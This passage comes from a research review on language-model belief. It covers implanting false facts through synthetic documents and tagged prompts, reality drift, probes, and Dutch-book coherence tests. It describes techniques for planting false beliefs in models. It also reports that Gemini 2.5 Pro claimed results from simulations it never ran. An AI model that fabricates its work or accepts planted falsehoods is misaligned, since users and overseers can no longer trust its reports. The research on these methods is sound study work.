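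The second number might reflect what remains of the model's original knowledge about cakes, but it could also come from the style of the generated documents. Slocum and colleagues broke the stricter probe down into simpler features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to express hidden states as combinations of a few recognisable patterns. Some features responded to false claims or conspiracy theories, and others to hypothetical scenarios or to whether something is normal. The generated documents contained words for surprise much more often than web pages do, so the probe may partly detect that the documents presented a fact as unexpected.

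A probe's classification of an implanted fact, whether as true or as distinct from true facts, therefore doesn't prove that the model accepts or rejects it. The failure on late events is the easiest to interpret because the model had no information about what really happened in Syria in December 2024. A probe could have flagged the false account only through some trace of the fine-tuning.

### Thousands of false facts in a tag

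Synthetic document finetuning requires a new training run for every set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (*Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, 2026) tried to train one model that would treat any fact in a special tag as its own knowledge. They generated about 10,000 false facts and hundreds of documents for most of them. During training, each document followed a tag containing its fact, and the model learned to predict the document but not the tag. Some tags contained true facts, so that the model would not learn to associate the tag with falsehood.

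They then tested Qwen3-8B on false facts that it had not seen in training. An answer counted only if the model acted on the fact and never cited the prompt as its source, even in its chain of thought. On simple questions, the share of answers that counted rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. Beyond the first 100 facts, each tenfold increase added about 0.1 on average.

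One tag claimed that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. When asked the company's age, the model used that founding date in its reasoning and calculated 28 years, taking the current year to be 2023. The new model came close to models trained on a single fact each on questions about consequences and on estimates, but it was weaker when the user pushed back.

The test facts were new, so the trained model had learned something general about how to use tagged claims. But the same generator wrote the training and test facts, and performance was lower on facts from two public datasets. The share on the public facts was about 0.16 after 100 training facts and 0.6 after 4,000, compared with 0.54 and 0.76 on the generated facts. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on about 90% of the tagged facts, but it mostly treated the tag as an instruction to follow, and at most 20% of its answers used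 the fact without citing the prompt.

### Looking for words such as "false" in the middle layers

Sutradhar and Roger also looked for internal signs of disbelief, using a method that doesn't require true and false labels. The Jacobian lens estimates which words a hidden state in a middle layer is pushing the model towards. It multiplies the hidden state *h* at layer *l* by a matrix *J*ₗ, which approximates how a change at that layer would alter the hidden state at the last layer. The model's own final steps then convert the result into a score for every token:

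token scores = *U* · norm(*J*ₗ*h*),

where norm is the model's final normalization and *U* is the matrix it normally uses to score tokens. The falsity readout is the number of words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" among the ten highest-scoring tokens. The list includes Chinese equivalents, because Qwen models use both languages. The table gives the average over layers 16 to 28 just after the model has read the tag.

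| Model | Fact in the tag | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Trained on one false fact | That fact | 0.006 |
| Trained on one false fact | Another false fact | 0.324 |
| Trained on many tagged facts | New false fact | 0.013 |
| Trained on many tagged facts | True fact | 0.010 |

The clearest result comes from the models trained on one false fact. After training, the sign of falsity disappeared for that fact but remained, in weaker form, for other falsehoods. The training therefore did more than suppress words like "wrong" everywhere.

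The last two rows are harder to interpret because training on many tagged facts also weakened the signal outside the tag. For false statements placed in the instructions without a tag, the readout fell from 1.74 in the original model to about 0.3 after training. Fitting a new lens to the trained model gave the same results, so the low readings didn't come from using the original model's lens. Training may have led the model to treat the tagged facts as true, or to stop checking statements in its instructions.

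The lens readout also failed to predict which false facts the trained model would still assert after being challenged. The trained model kept to the false fact after two rebuttals in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model, so the readout and the behaviour are consistent across the two models. But within the trained model, the readout's AUROC for separating facts the model sometimes kept to from those it never did was only 0.47, about the same as guessing.

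### Damage to the line between real and invented

Learning a falsehood can also change a model's judgments about things that have nothing to do with it. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, found that after synthetic document finetuning, chat models often classified unrelated fictional things as real. They call this reality drift. To measure it, they asked questions such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional?", started the model's answer with "It is", and compared the probabilities of the two possible next words:

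*p* = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional)).

The separation is the average *p* for real things minus the average for made-up ones, so a perfect score is 100 percentage points. Most of their training documents described assistants with hidden habits, such as a concern for animal welfare, and also mentioned invented companies and products. After this training, Qwen3-14B gave the Tyrell Corporation, from the film *Blade Runner*, a 53% chance of being real, up from 3%. For Harry Potter, the figure rose from 1% to 55%. Sutradhar and Roger asked their models the same kind of question, and the table includes their result.

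| Model and training documents | Separation before | Separation after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, hidden habits | 87.4 | 31.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, hidden habits | 78.0 | 22.6 |
| Qwen3-14B, false facts (average of five) | 87.3 | 67.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, one false fact (Sutradhar and Roger) | 93.8 | 62.0 |

A truth probe also detected the damage in Qwen3-14B, where the gap between its scores for real and made-up things fell from 30.0 to 9.7 points. Most of the change came from real things, whose score fell from 76% to 60%, while the score for made-up things rose only from 45% to 50%. The gap narrowed on both measures, but they differ in which side moved. This is another reason not to treat a probe's score as the model's opinion.

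Reality drift complicates the tests of implanted facts, because a model that more readily treats invented claims as true will also accept the implanted one. Drift can't fully explain the results, since models trained on one false fact still showed signs of falsity for others. It also isn't an inevitable result of learning falsehoods. When Nutter and colleagues trained a base model on the documents before post-training, it rated made-up things only 5 points higher than a comparison model did. Much of the drift therefore seems to come from training on such documents after post-training. Markers at the start of each document, like those Slocum and colleagues used, also removed most of the drift, but they made the model express the trained habits less strongly.

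### Why some falsehoods take hold

In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, the best predictor of success was the probability the model had assigned to the false answer before training. On most of their tests, this probability explained about 60% of the variation in success between facts. Egregious facts also needed more varied text. Acceptance of one, an invented programming convention, fell from 80% to 50% when the researchers repeated 2,000 documents instead of using 40,000 different ones. Acceptance of more plausible facts hardly fell.

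A model might resist gross falsehoods because its facts are connected. An inverse cube law of gravity, for example, conflicts with the orbits of planets, the length of the year and much else that the model has learned. A model that relied only on how often each version appeared in its original training data would also resist, because that data must have stated the inverse square law many times. Both explanations predict resistance to most of the egregious facts.

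Few texts can ever have denied that Roman concrete absorbs methane, so the main obstacle to a model accepting this subtle falsehood is its general knowledge of chemistry. That knowledge did little to stop the models from accepting and defending such claims. The stricter probe did pick out the subtle falsehoods, which may mean that the models retained some trace of the conflict with their earlier knowledge, or only that the training documents had presented the claims as surprising. Across several model families with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models accepted the implanted facts at least as readily as smaller ones, though they may simply learn more from the same documents.

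Models' acceptance of plausible falsehoods is stronger evidence for the opposing view, that what a model treats as true follows its training text. In one experiment, every document opened with a warning that it was written to make language models believe something false. The warnings reduced the models' acceptance of only the egregious falsehoods, even though the models could recognise the documents as false when asked. Replacing the experts and institutions in the documents with more or less credible ones made no clear difference. This is some evidence against the idea that models sort text by the reliability of its source, at least during a short period of fine-tuning.

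Implanting false facts did fail when Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations whose instructions said the facts were false and told it to pretend they were true. When they removed those instructions for the test, the model went back to the true answers. They suggest that the training had changed a role the model could play but not its ordinary answers.

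## Whether a model's answers fit together

Slocum and colleagues trained a model on an inverse cube law of gravity. The model used the law to solve problems, but called it false when asked to find the error in a text. A person can see that these answers conflict without knowing any physics. Researchers can test any model this way, by asking it about several related statements and checking whether all its answers could be right at once.

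A model's probabilities fit together if they are coherent. Coherence requires that the probabilities of an event and its complement add up to 1, that the probabilities of an event's mutually exclusive parts add up to the probability of the whole event, and that a conclusion is at least as probable as all its premises being true together.

### Dutch books

A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gives a simple case. Exactly one of two events, A and B, will occur, and someone gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5. If these probabilities are fair prices, that person should be willing to pay 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1 if A occurs, and 0.50 for a similar ticket on B. Whoever sells both tickets collects 1.10 and pays out 1.

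The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a bettor can construct a Dutch book, a combination of bets that makes money in every outcome, against probabilities for a finite set of events if and only if those probabilities are incoherent. When bets are priced at coherent probabilities, every combination of them has an expected profit of zero, so none can make money in every outcome.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use the size of the largest sure win as a measure of incoherence:

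profit = max over *b* of [ min over outcomes *j* of Σᵢ *b*ᵢ(*M*ᵢⱼ − *p*ᵢ) ].

Here *p*ᵢ is the model's probability for event *i*, and *M*ᵢⱼ is 1 if the event happens in outcome *j* and 0 if it doesn't. The bettor buys *b*ᵢ tickets on the event, or sells them if *b*ᵢ is negative, and may trade at most one ticket in total. In one example, *z* is a stock's next-day return divided by the standard deviation of its recent daily returns.

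| Event | Model's probability | Bet |
|---|---|---|
| *z* is between −1 and 0 | 0.4000 | Buy a third of a ticket |
| *z* is between 0 and 1 | 0.3833 | Buy a third of a ticket |
| *z* is between −1 and 1 | 0.8167 | Sell a third of a ticket |

The first two events make up the third, so their probabilities should add up to 0.8167, but they add up to 0.7833. The bettor pays 0.7833/3, or about 0.261, for tickets on the first two events and collects 0.8167/3, or about 0.272, by selling a ticket on the third. If *z* ends up between −1 and 1, one of the purchased tickets pays a third and the bettor owes a third on the ticket sold. Otherwise no ticket pays anything. The bettor therefore keeps about 0.011 either way.

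The same number also measures how far the probabilities are from coherence. Raising the first two by 0.011 and lowering the third by 0.011 makes them coherent, and changing each by less than 0.011 would not. In general, the profit is the smallest amount x such that changing each probability by at most x can make them coherent.

### Fifteen models and the stock market

Andrews and Sarkar gave each of 15 models a stock's returns on the previous 60 days, without naming the company. They divided the next day's return into four ranges and asked about all 14 events made up of one, two or three of these ranges. They asked each question in a separate session, as if from a different user, and repeated this for 100 combinations of stock and date.

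The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The largest correction needed to make a model's probabilities consistent was therefore, on average, about 0.2 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and about 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2. Rounding could explain a profit of at most 0.00005. Chance variation between answers was not the main cause either, at least for GPT-OSS-120B, since 95% of its answers were identical across five attempts.

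More coherent models also tended to forecast better, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between profit and Brier score. But the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, while the profits differed by a factor of about 100. Some models' training data may also have included the actual returns. Both measures could simply reflect general ability, so the correlation doesn't show that making a model more coherent would make it more accurate.

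Incoherence grew when the questions had more logical connections. Adding events that involved two stocks at once raised the average profit from betting against GPT-OSS-120B by 0.0024. Extra questions can only add to a bettor's opportunities, so Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets of equal size. In the linked sets, some joint events added up exactly to another event in the set, while in the dispersed sets they did not. The profit was higher in the linked sets, by about 0.001 for two stocks and 0.002 for two days. But a linked set has one more equation to satisfy, so a model that answered both kinds of set equally carelessly would still break more rules in the linked one. Connected questions therefore expose more contradictions, but the comparison doesn't show that the model reasons worse about them.

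Irrelevant remarks had a much larger effect, raising the profit as much as tenfold. The largest increases came from a gut feeling that "the probability is around 70%", from someone who admitted to knowing little about forecasting, and from a user's statement of optimism. Even a mention of having had coffee that morning raised the profit. An anchor such as the 70% figure could raise it by pulling every answer towards the same number. If a model would have given 0.3 to an event and 0.7 to its complement, and the remark moves each answer a fifth of the way towards 0.7, the answers become 0.38 and 0.7, which add up to 1.08 instead of 1.

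Relevant information didn't reliably help. A summary of how often past returns had fallen in each range lowered the profit, but instructions for making the forecast from those frequencies raised it, and so did a news headline about the company. The researchers tested these variations only on GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts of stock returns.

*Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) uses sensitivity to context as a sign that a model's answer may be wrong. It measures how much the distribution of answers changes when a neutral sentence is added before the question. For example, a question about one singer's EP was preceded by a remark that artists can release an EP in any year. Stable answers were more often right. Averaged over 16 models, stability predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.82 on short factual questions and 0.92 on simple word problems, slightly better than agreement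 between repeated answers to the unchanged question. On school statistics questions, the AUROC was only 0.60. A model can also repeat the same mistake in every context.

### Separate chats and a single conversation

When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions into one prompt, GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence almost disappeared. Filbry and colleagues found a similar contrast with questions about future political, economic and other events. They tested whether the probabilities of exclusive possibilities added up, whether a broader event was at least as probable as a narrower one, and whether two descriptions of the same event got the same probability. In separate chats, answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen2.5-32B broke most of these rules in more than half of the scenarios. Within one conversation, Gemini's answers broke them in three of the 30 scenarios and Gemma's in one.

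The models can evidently apply the rules to answers already in the conversation. This doesn't require their probabilities to be coherent before they are questioned, because a model can fit its second answer to its first.

Coherence also applies to how a model updates its probabilities on new evidence. Bayes' rule requires the updated probability of a hypothesis to be proportional to its earlier probability times the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Filbry and colleagues tested this with invented classes of protein and simulated laboratory measurements, and stated all the necessary probabilities in the prompt. Models that answered without reasoning soon drifted far from the correct values, while modern models with reasoning matched them almost exactly. In a harder version that required numerical simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the output of simulations it had never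 run. When given access to Python, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the right answer.

### Negation, "and" and "if"

A model should be coherent about what a text says, as well as about uncertain quantities such as those in stock forecasts. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) used 160 texts to which exactly one of three labels applies. When the text was a pair of sentences, for example, the labels were that the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The paper asked separately whether each label applied and whether it did not.

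When Qwen3.8-27B answered without reasoning, the sum of its probabilities for a statement and its negation differed from 1 by 0.293 on average. In 196 of 480 pairs, it rejected both. The word "not" can't be the whole explanation, because the model also accepted "the label is either Y or Z" too rarely, and that means the same as "the label is not X". The average gap shrank to 0.122 when the model wrote its probabilities as numbers, instead of researchers reading them from its next-token scores. How coherent a model appears therefore depends on which of its outputs researchers treat as its probability. Jev, a commercial model designed to return probabilities instead of text, had a gap of only 0.064, but its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average.

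Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, tested four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on negation, paraphrase, "and", "if" and transitive relations such as "higher than". The median profit over the main tests was close to zero for Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. This is weak evidence of coherence, because a model that answers "yes" to everything with certainty violates only the negation rule, of the rules tested. Both models gave nearly certain answers to most questions, and the 7-billion-parameter model was still incoherent where it was probably unsure. In the negation and paraphrase tests, its median profit was 0.000 for capitals but 0.43 for mountain heights and 0.48 for river lengths.

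The results for "if" look worst, with a median profit of 0.495 for the 7-billion-parameter model, but they are also the hardest to interpret. If a model accepts "if P then Q" and P but rejects Q, a bettor can make a profit of at most a third, so this error can't explain a value near 0.5. For a profit that high, the model must reject an "if" statement while also rejecting its first part or accepting its second. Textbook logic counts "if Lima is in Norway, then Paris is in France" as true, but most people wouldn't call it true, a problem Dragonevskiy acknowledges.

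The same proposition could also have different prices in different formats. When the researcher asked each question both as yes or no in Russian and as true or false in English, a bettor could make a guaranteed profit averaging 0.064 against the 7-billion-parameter model by trading between the two formats.

Dragonevskiy argues that training on text prediction can cause this kind of inconsistency. Suppose half of all authors assert a claim and half deny it, and 80% of the first group write formally while 80% of the second write informally. A perfect predictor of this text gives the claim a probability of 0.8 after a formal question and 0.2 after an informal one. Buying a ticket at 0.2 and selling another at 0.8 makes a profit of 0.6 whether or not the claim is true. More training data of the same kind would not remove the inconsistency. The predictions are correct for this text because style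 is evidence of who is writing, but a user's choice of style is not evidence about whether the claim is true. The argument fits the persona account, in which a model answers as the kind of author that the context suggests.

In a September 2026 study of belief stability, Dies and colleagues measured how often a belief survives when the model considers it alongside others. They tested coherence in the model's hidden states instead of its answers, using a probe that gives each statement probabilities of being true, false or neither. In the logic they adopted, "Given *x*, *P*" is neither true nor false if *x* is false, and otherwise has the same status as *P*. "Given *x*, *P*" therefore can't be more likely to be true than *P* alone.

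At most 0.21% of the pairs satisfied all the conditions of this logic exactly in any combination of model and subject. But when *x* is very unlikely to be false, the conditions leave almost no room for measurement error, so the size of the violations is more informative than the share of pairs that pass. The typical correction was 1.5 percentage points per probability for cities, 5.2 for drugs and 6.2 for definitions.

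A belief's own probability explained less than half of the differences in stability. The same beliefs tended to be unusually fragile across different models, though the correlations were modest (0.23 to 0.31). Less stable beliefs also tended to shift more when a user challenged them, but this effect was clearly above zero in only 11 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, which weakens the evidence for a link between stability and behaviour.

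### One belief behind sixteen answers

These tests check for violations of exact rules. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked instead whether a single degree of belief can predict what a model will do. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. The models had to judge whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average result.

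Each case had 16 prompts: one for a probability, two for a rough rating of the probability, and 13 for a decision, such as whether to test the patient. Some decision prompts described the same problem in different terms. A model should make the same choice whether it is told to act if the probability exceeds a third, told that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet at two to one.

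The researchers assumed that each case has one hidden value *z* between 0 and 1, and that the chance of a "yes" to decision prompt *j* depends on it as

logit Pr(yes) = α*ⱼ* + β*ⱼ* logit(*z*),

where logit(*x*) = log(*x*/(1 − *x*)) and β*ⱼ* is positive. The chance of a "yes" therefore rises steadily with *z* and reaches one half at a threshold that the two constants determine. If β is 4 and α is 2.77, for instance, the threshold is a third. At *z* = 0.5 the model acts 94% of the time, and at *z* = 0.2 only 6%. The restriction matters because a single number could reproduce any behaviour if the formula were flexible enough.

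The researchers then inferred *z* from a model's probability judgments and used it to predict the model's decisions. They also inferred *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the probability judgments. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions for less capable models were much less accurate. Adding a second hidden value did not detectably improve the predictions. For the best models, predictions stayed accurate in a domain and with a framing that the researchers had not used to fit the formula.

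A capable model's stated probability was also a good measure of *z*. For the best models, it alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weaker models were more sensitive to framing, and their probability threshold for acting was often higher when the prompt described the decision as a bet.

The method shows that the answers share a common source, but not whether that source is a considered judgment or a crude cue. If a model based all 16 answers on the patient's age, one number would predict them just as well.

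### How answers can share a belief and still be incoherent

Smolin and Wilder's results seem to conflict with Andrews and Sarkar's, but the two studies measure different things. An invented example with three patients shows how both can be right:

| Patient | Belief in disease (*z*) | Stated probability of disease | Stated probability of no disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
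| Second | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Third | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

Both columns of answers follow the underlying belief perfectly, so anyone who knew *z* could always put the patients in the right order. Concordance is therefore perfect, since it depends only on order. The answers are still incoherent, because coherence depends on their exact values and each pair adds up to 1.10. Anyone who sold the model both tickets for any patient would make a sure profit of 0.05 per ticket.

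The studies also used different questions. All of Smolin and Wilder's prompts for a case concerned a single event, so they could not test whether a model's belief about one event fits its belief about another. Most of Andrews and Sarkar's rules concern that fit. A model could have a definite degree of belief about each event and still fail to connect them, much as a model can store two premises without storing their conclusion. Incoherence as small as GPT-OSS-120B's would also hardly show up in a test of ordering.

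### Whether this counts as belief

Smolin and Wilder's approach suits a position called interpretationism. They quote the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, who hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) point out that very simple creatures can have beliefs on this view.

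An interpretationist treats successful prediction from one value of *z* as direct evidence of belief, and Dutch books as evidence against belief because they count against rationality. How strong that counterevidence is depends on what "well enough" means. Smolin and Wilder note that people also contradict themselves about probabilities and respond to framing. A standard that excludes models for any incoherence would therefore exclude people too.

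Critics reject the standard. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, argues that it attributes mental states to systems that don't have them. The cognitive roboticist Murray Shanahan, in *Talking about Large Language Models*, holds that a bare language model has no beliefs in the full sense, because it only models which words are likely to come next and can't check them against the world. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words need certain intentions behind them to have literal meaning, and that models can't plausibly have such intentions. If so, a model that answers "0.6" hasn't stated a probability, even if the number predicts its next decision well.

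Others look for beliefs inside the system. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes this representationalist approach, which searches for internal states that carry information and could be beliefs. Its supporters consider probes and steering more relevant than bets. Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria belong to this tradition. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* covers both internal representations and dispositions to act.

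*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that context easily changes a language model's beliefs, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. This is a practical difficulty for every account that relies on prediction, because an observer who infers a belief from one conversation may predict the next one badly.

This raises the question of whose belief it is. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers says a system has "quasi-beliefs" if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of a believer, whether or not it really believes anything. He assigns them to virtual entities tied to a thread of conversation, rather than to the model in the abstract or to the hardware. Goldstein takes a similar position in a comment on pauldfr's Substack, suggesting that talk of personas comes from a misguided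 search for one set of beliefs for the whole model.

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, defend three candidates. The first is the virtual instance, roughly the model as it runs through one conversation. They argue that attention gives it a kind of psychological continuity by connecting each token to earlier ones. The other two are personas. One is a character within a single conversation, and the other is a character the model can produce in many.

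Contradictory answers in separate chats mean that the model contradicts itself if the model is the believer, but they resemble a disagreement between two people if each conversation is a separate believer. Filbry and colleagues' results suggest that, in the second case, each believer is fairly coherent. Someone who combines the answers to make a decision faces the same losses either way.

Smolin and Wilder's data suggest that some of what a model appears to believe comes from its weights and some forms during the conversation. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case several times, then asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. Differences between the pieces of reasoning explained about half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case. A belief inferred from one piece of reasoning still helped predict decisions after another, though usually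 less well.

### Training for coherence and its limits

Ordinary training scores each answer separately, so it never directly penalises a contradiction between two of them. *Position* (2026) proposes to change this with a combined objective:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × inconsistency between related answers.

λ sets the weight given to consistency. The relation can be equivalence, entailment or any other relation that should hold between answers. Akyürek and colleagues use deductive closure training for the same purpose, adding consistent consequences to the training data.

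Methods that enforce consistency have to prevent a model from giving consistent but useless answers. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) enforces a rule when the model answers, without further training. If the answer to a hypothesis is "true", the answer to its negation must be "false", and if one is "unknown", the other must be too. A model that always answered "unknown" would follow this rule. The paper therefore distinguishes cases where the premises leave the question open from cases where the model only fails to work out the answer.

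A consistency rule also doesn't determine which of two conflicting answers should change. *Self-CTRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to make a model's stated rules match its behaviour. In one of its examples, a model's stated rule is to refuse a certain kind of request, but the model complies. Training can resolve the conflict by making the model refuse or by loosening the stated rule, and both count as success.

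Dragonevskiy trained models against a bettor, adding the bettor's guaranteed profit to the training loss. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the median profit from bets on a statement and its negation fell to 0.003, compared with 0.331 after ordinary fine-tuning on facts. But in two of the four runs, accuracy on simple chains of inference fell to chance. The models in those runs kept the bettor's profit low either by giving every statement a probability of 0.5 or by giving extreme probabilities that agreed with one another but not with the facts.

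The betting test does not rule out the second solution. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. These forecasts are absurd, but no set of bets makes money against them in every possible outcome.

Replacing an incoherent set of probabilities with the nearest coherent set always improves accuracy, as measured by the Brier score, whichever outcome occurs. Changing the 0.6 and 0.5 of the first example to 0.55 and 0.45 lowers the total squared error from 0.41 to 0.405 if A occurs, and from 0.61 to 0.605 if B does. The gain depends on how incoherent the original probabilities were, and it can be tiny even when they were far from the truth.

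Adding a penalty for wrong probabilities on statements known to be true or false made training much more reliable. In eight of ten new runs the model stayed accurate and informative, and the median profit from negation averaged 0.0015. Average accuracy on new facts was 85%, about the same as after ordinary fine-tuning. The penalty alone produced part of the improvement on negation, but only the bettor reduced differences between question formats. At 7 billion parameters the method was less stable, and accuracy on facts fell to chance in one of four runs. The penalty requires labelled facts, so it can't directly prevent consistent errors on questions whose answers nobody knows.
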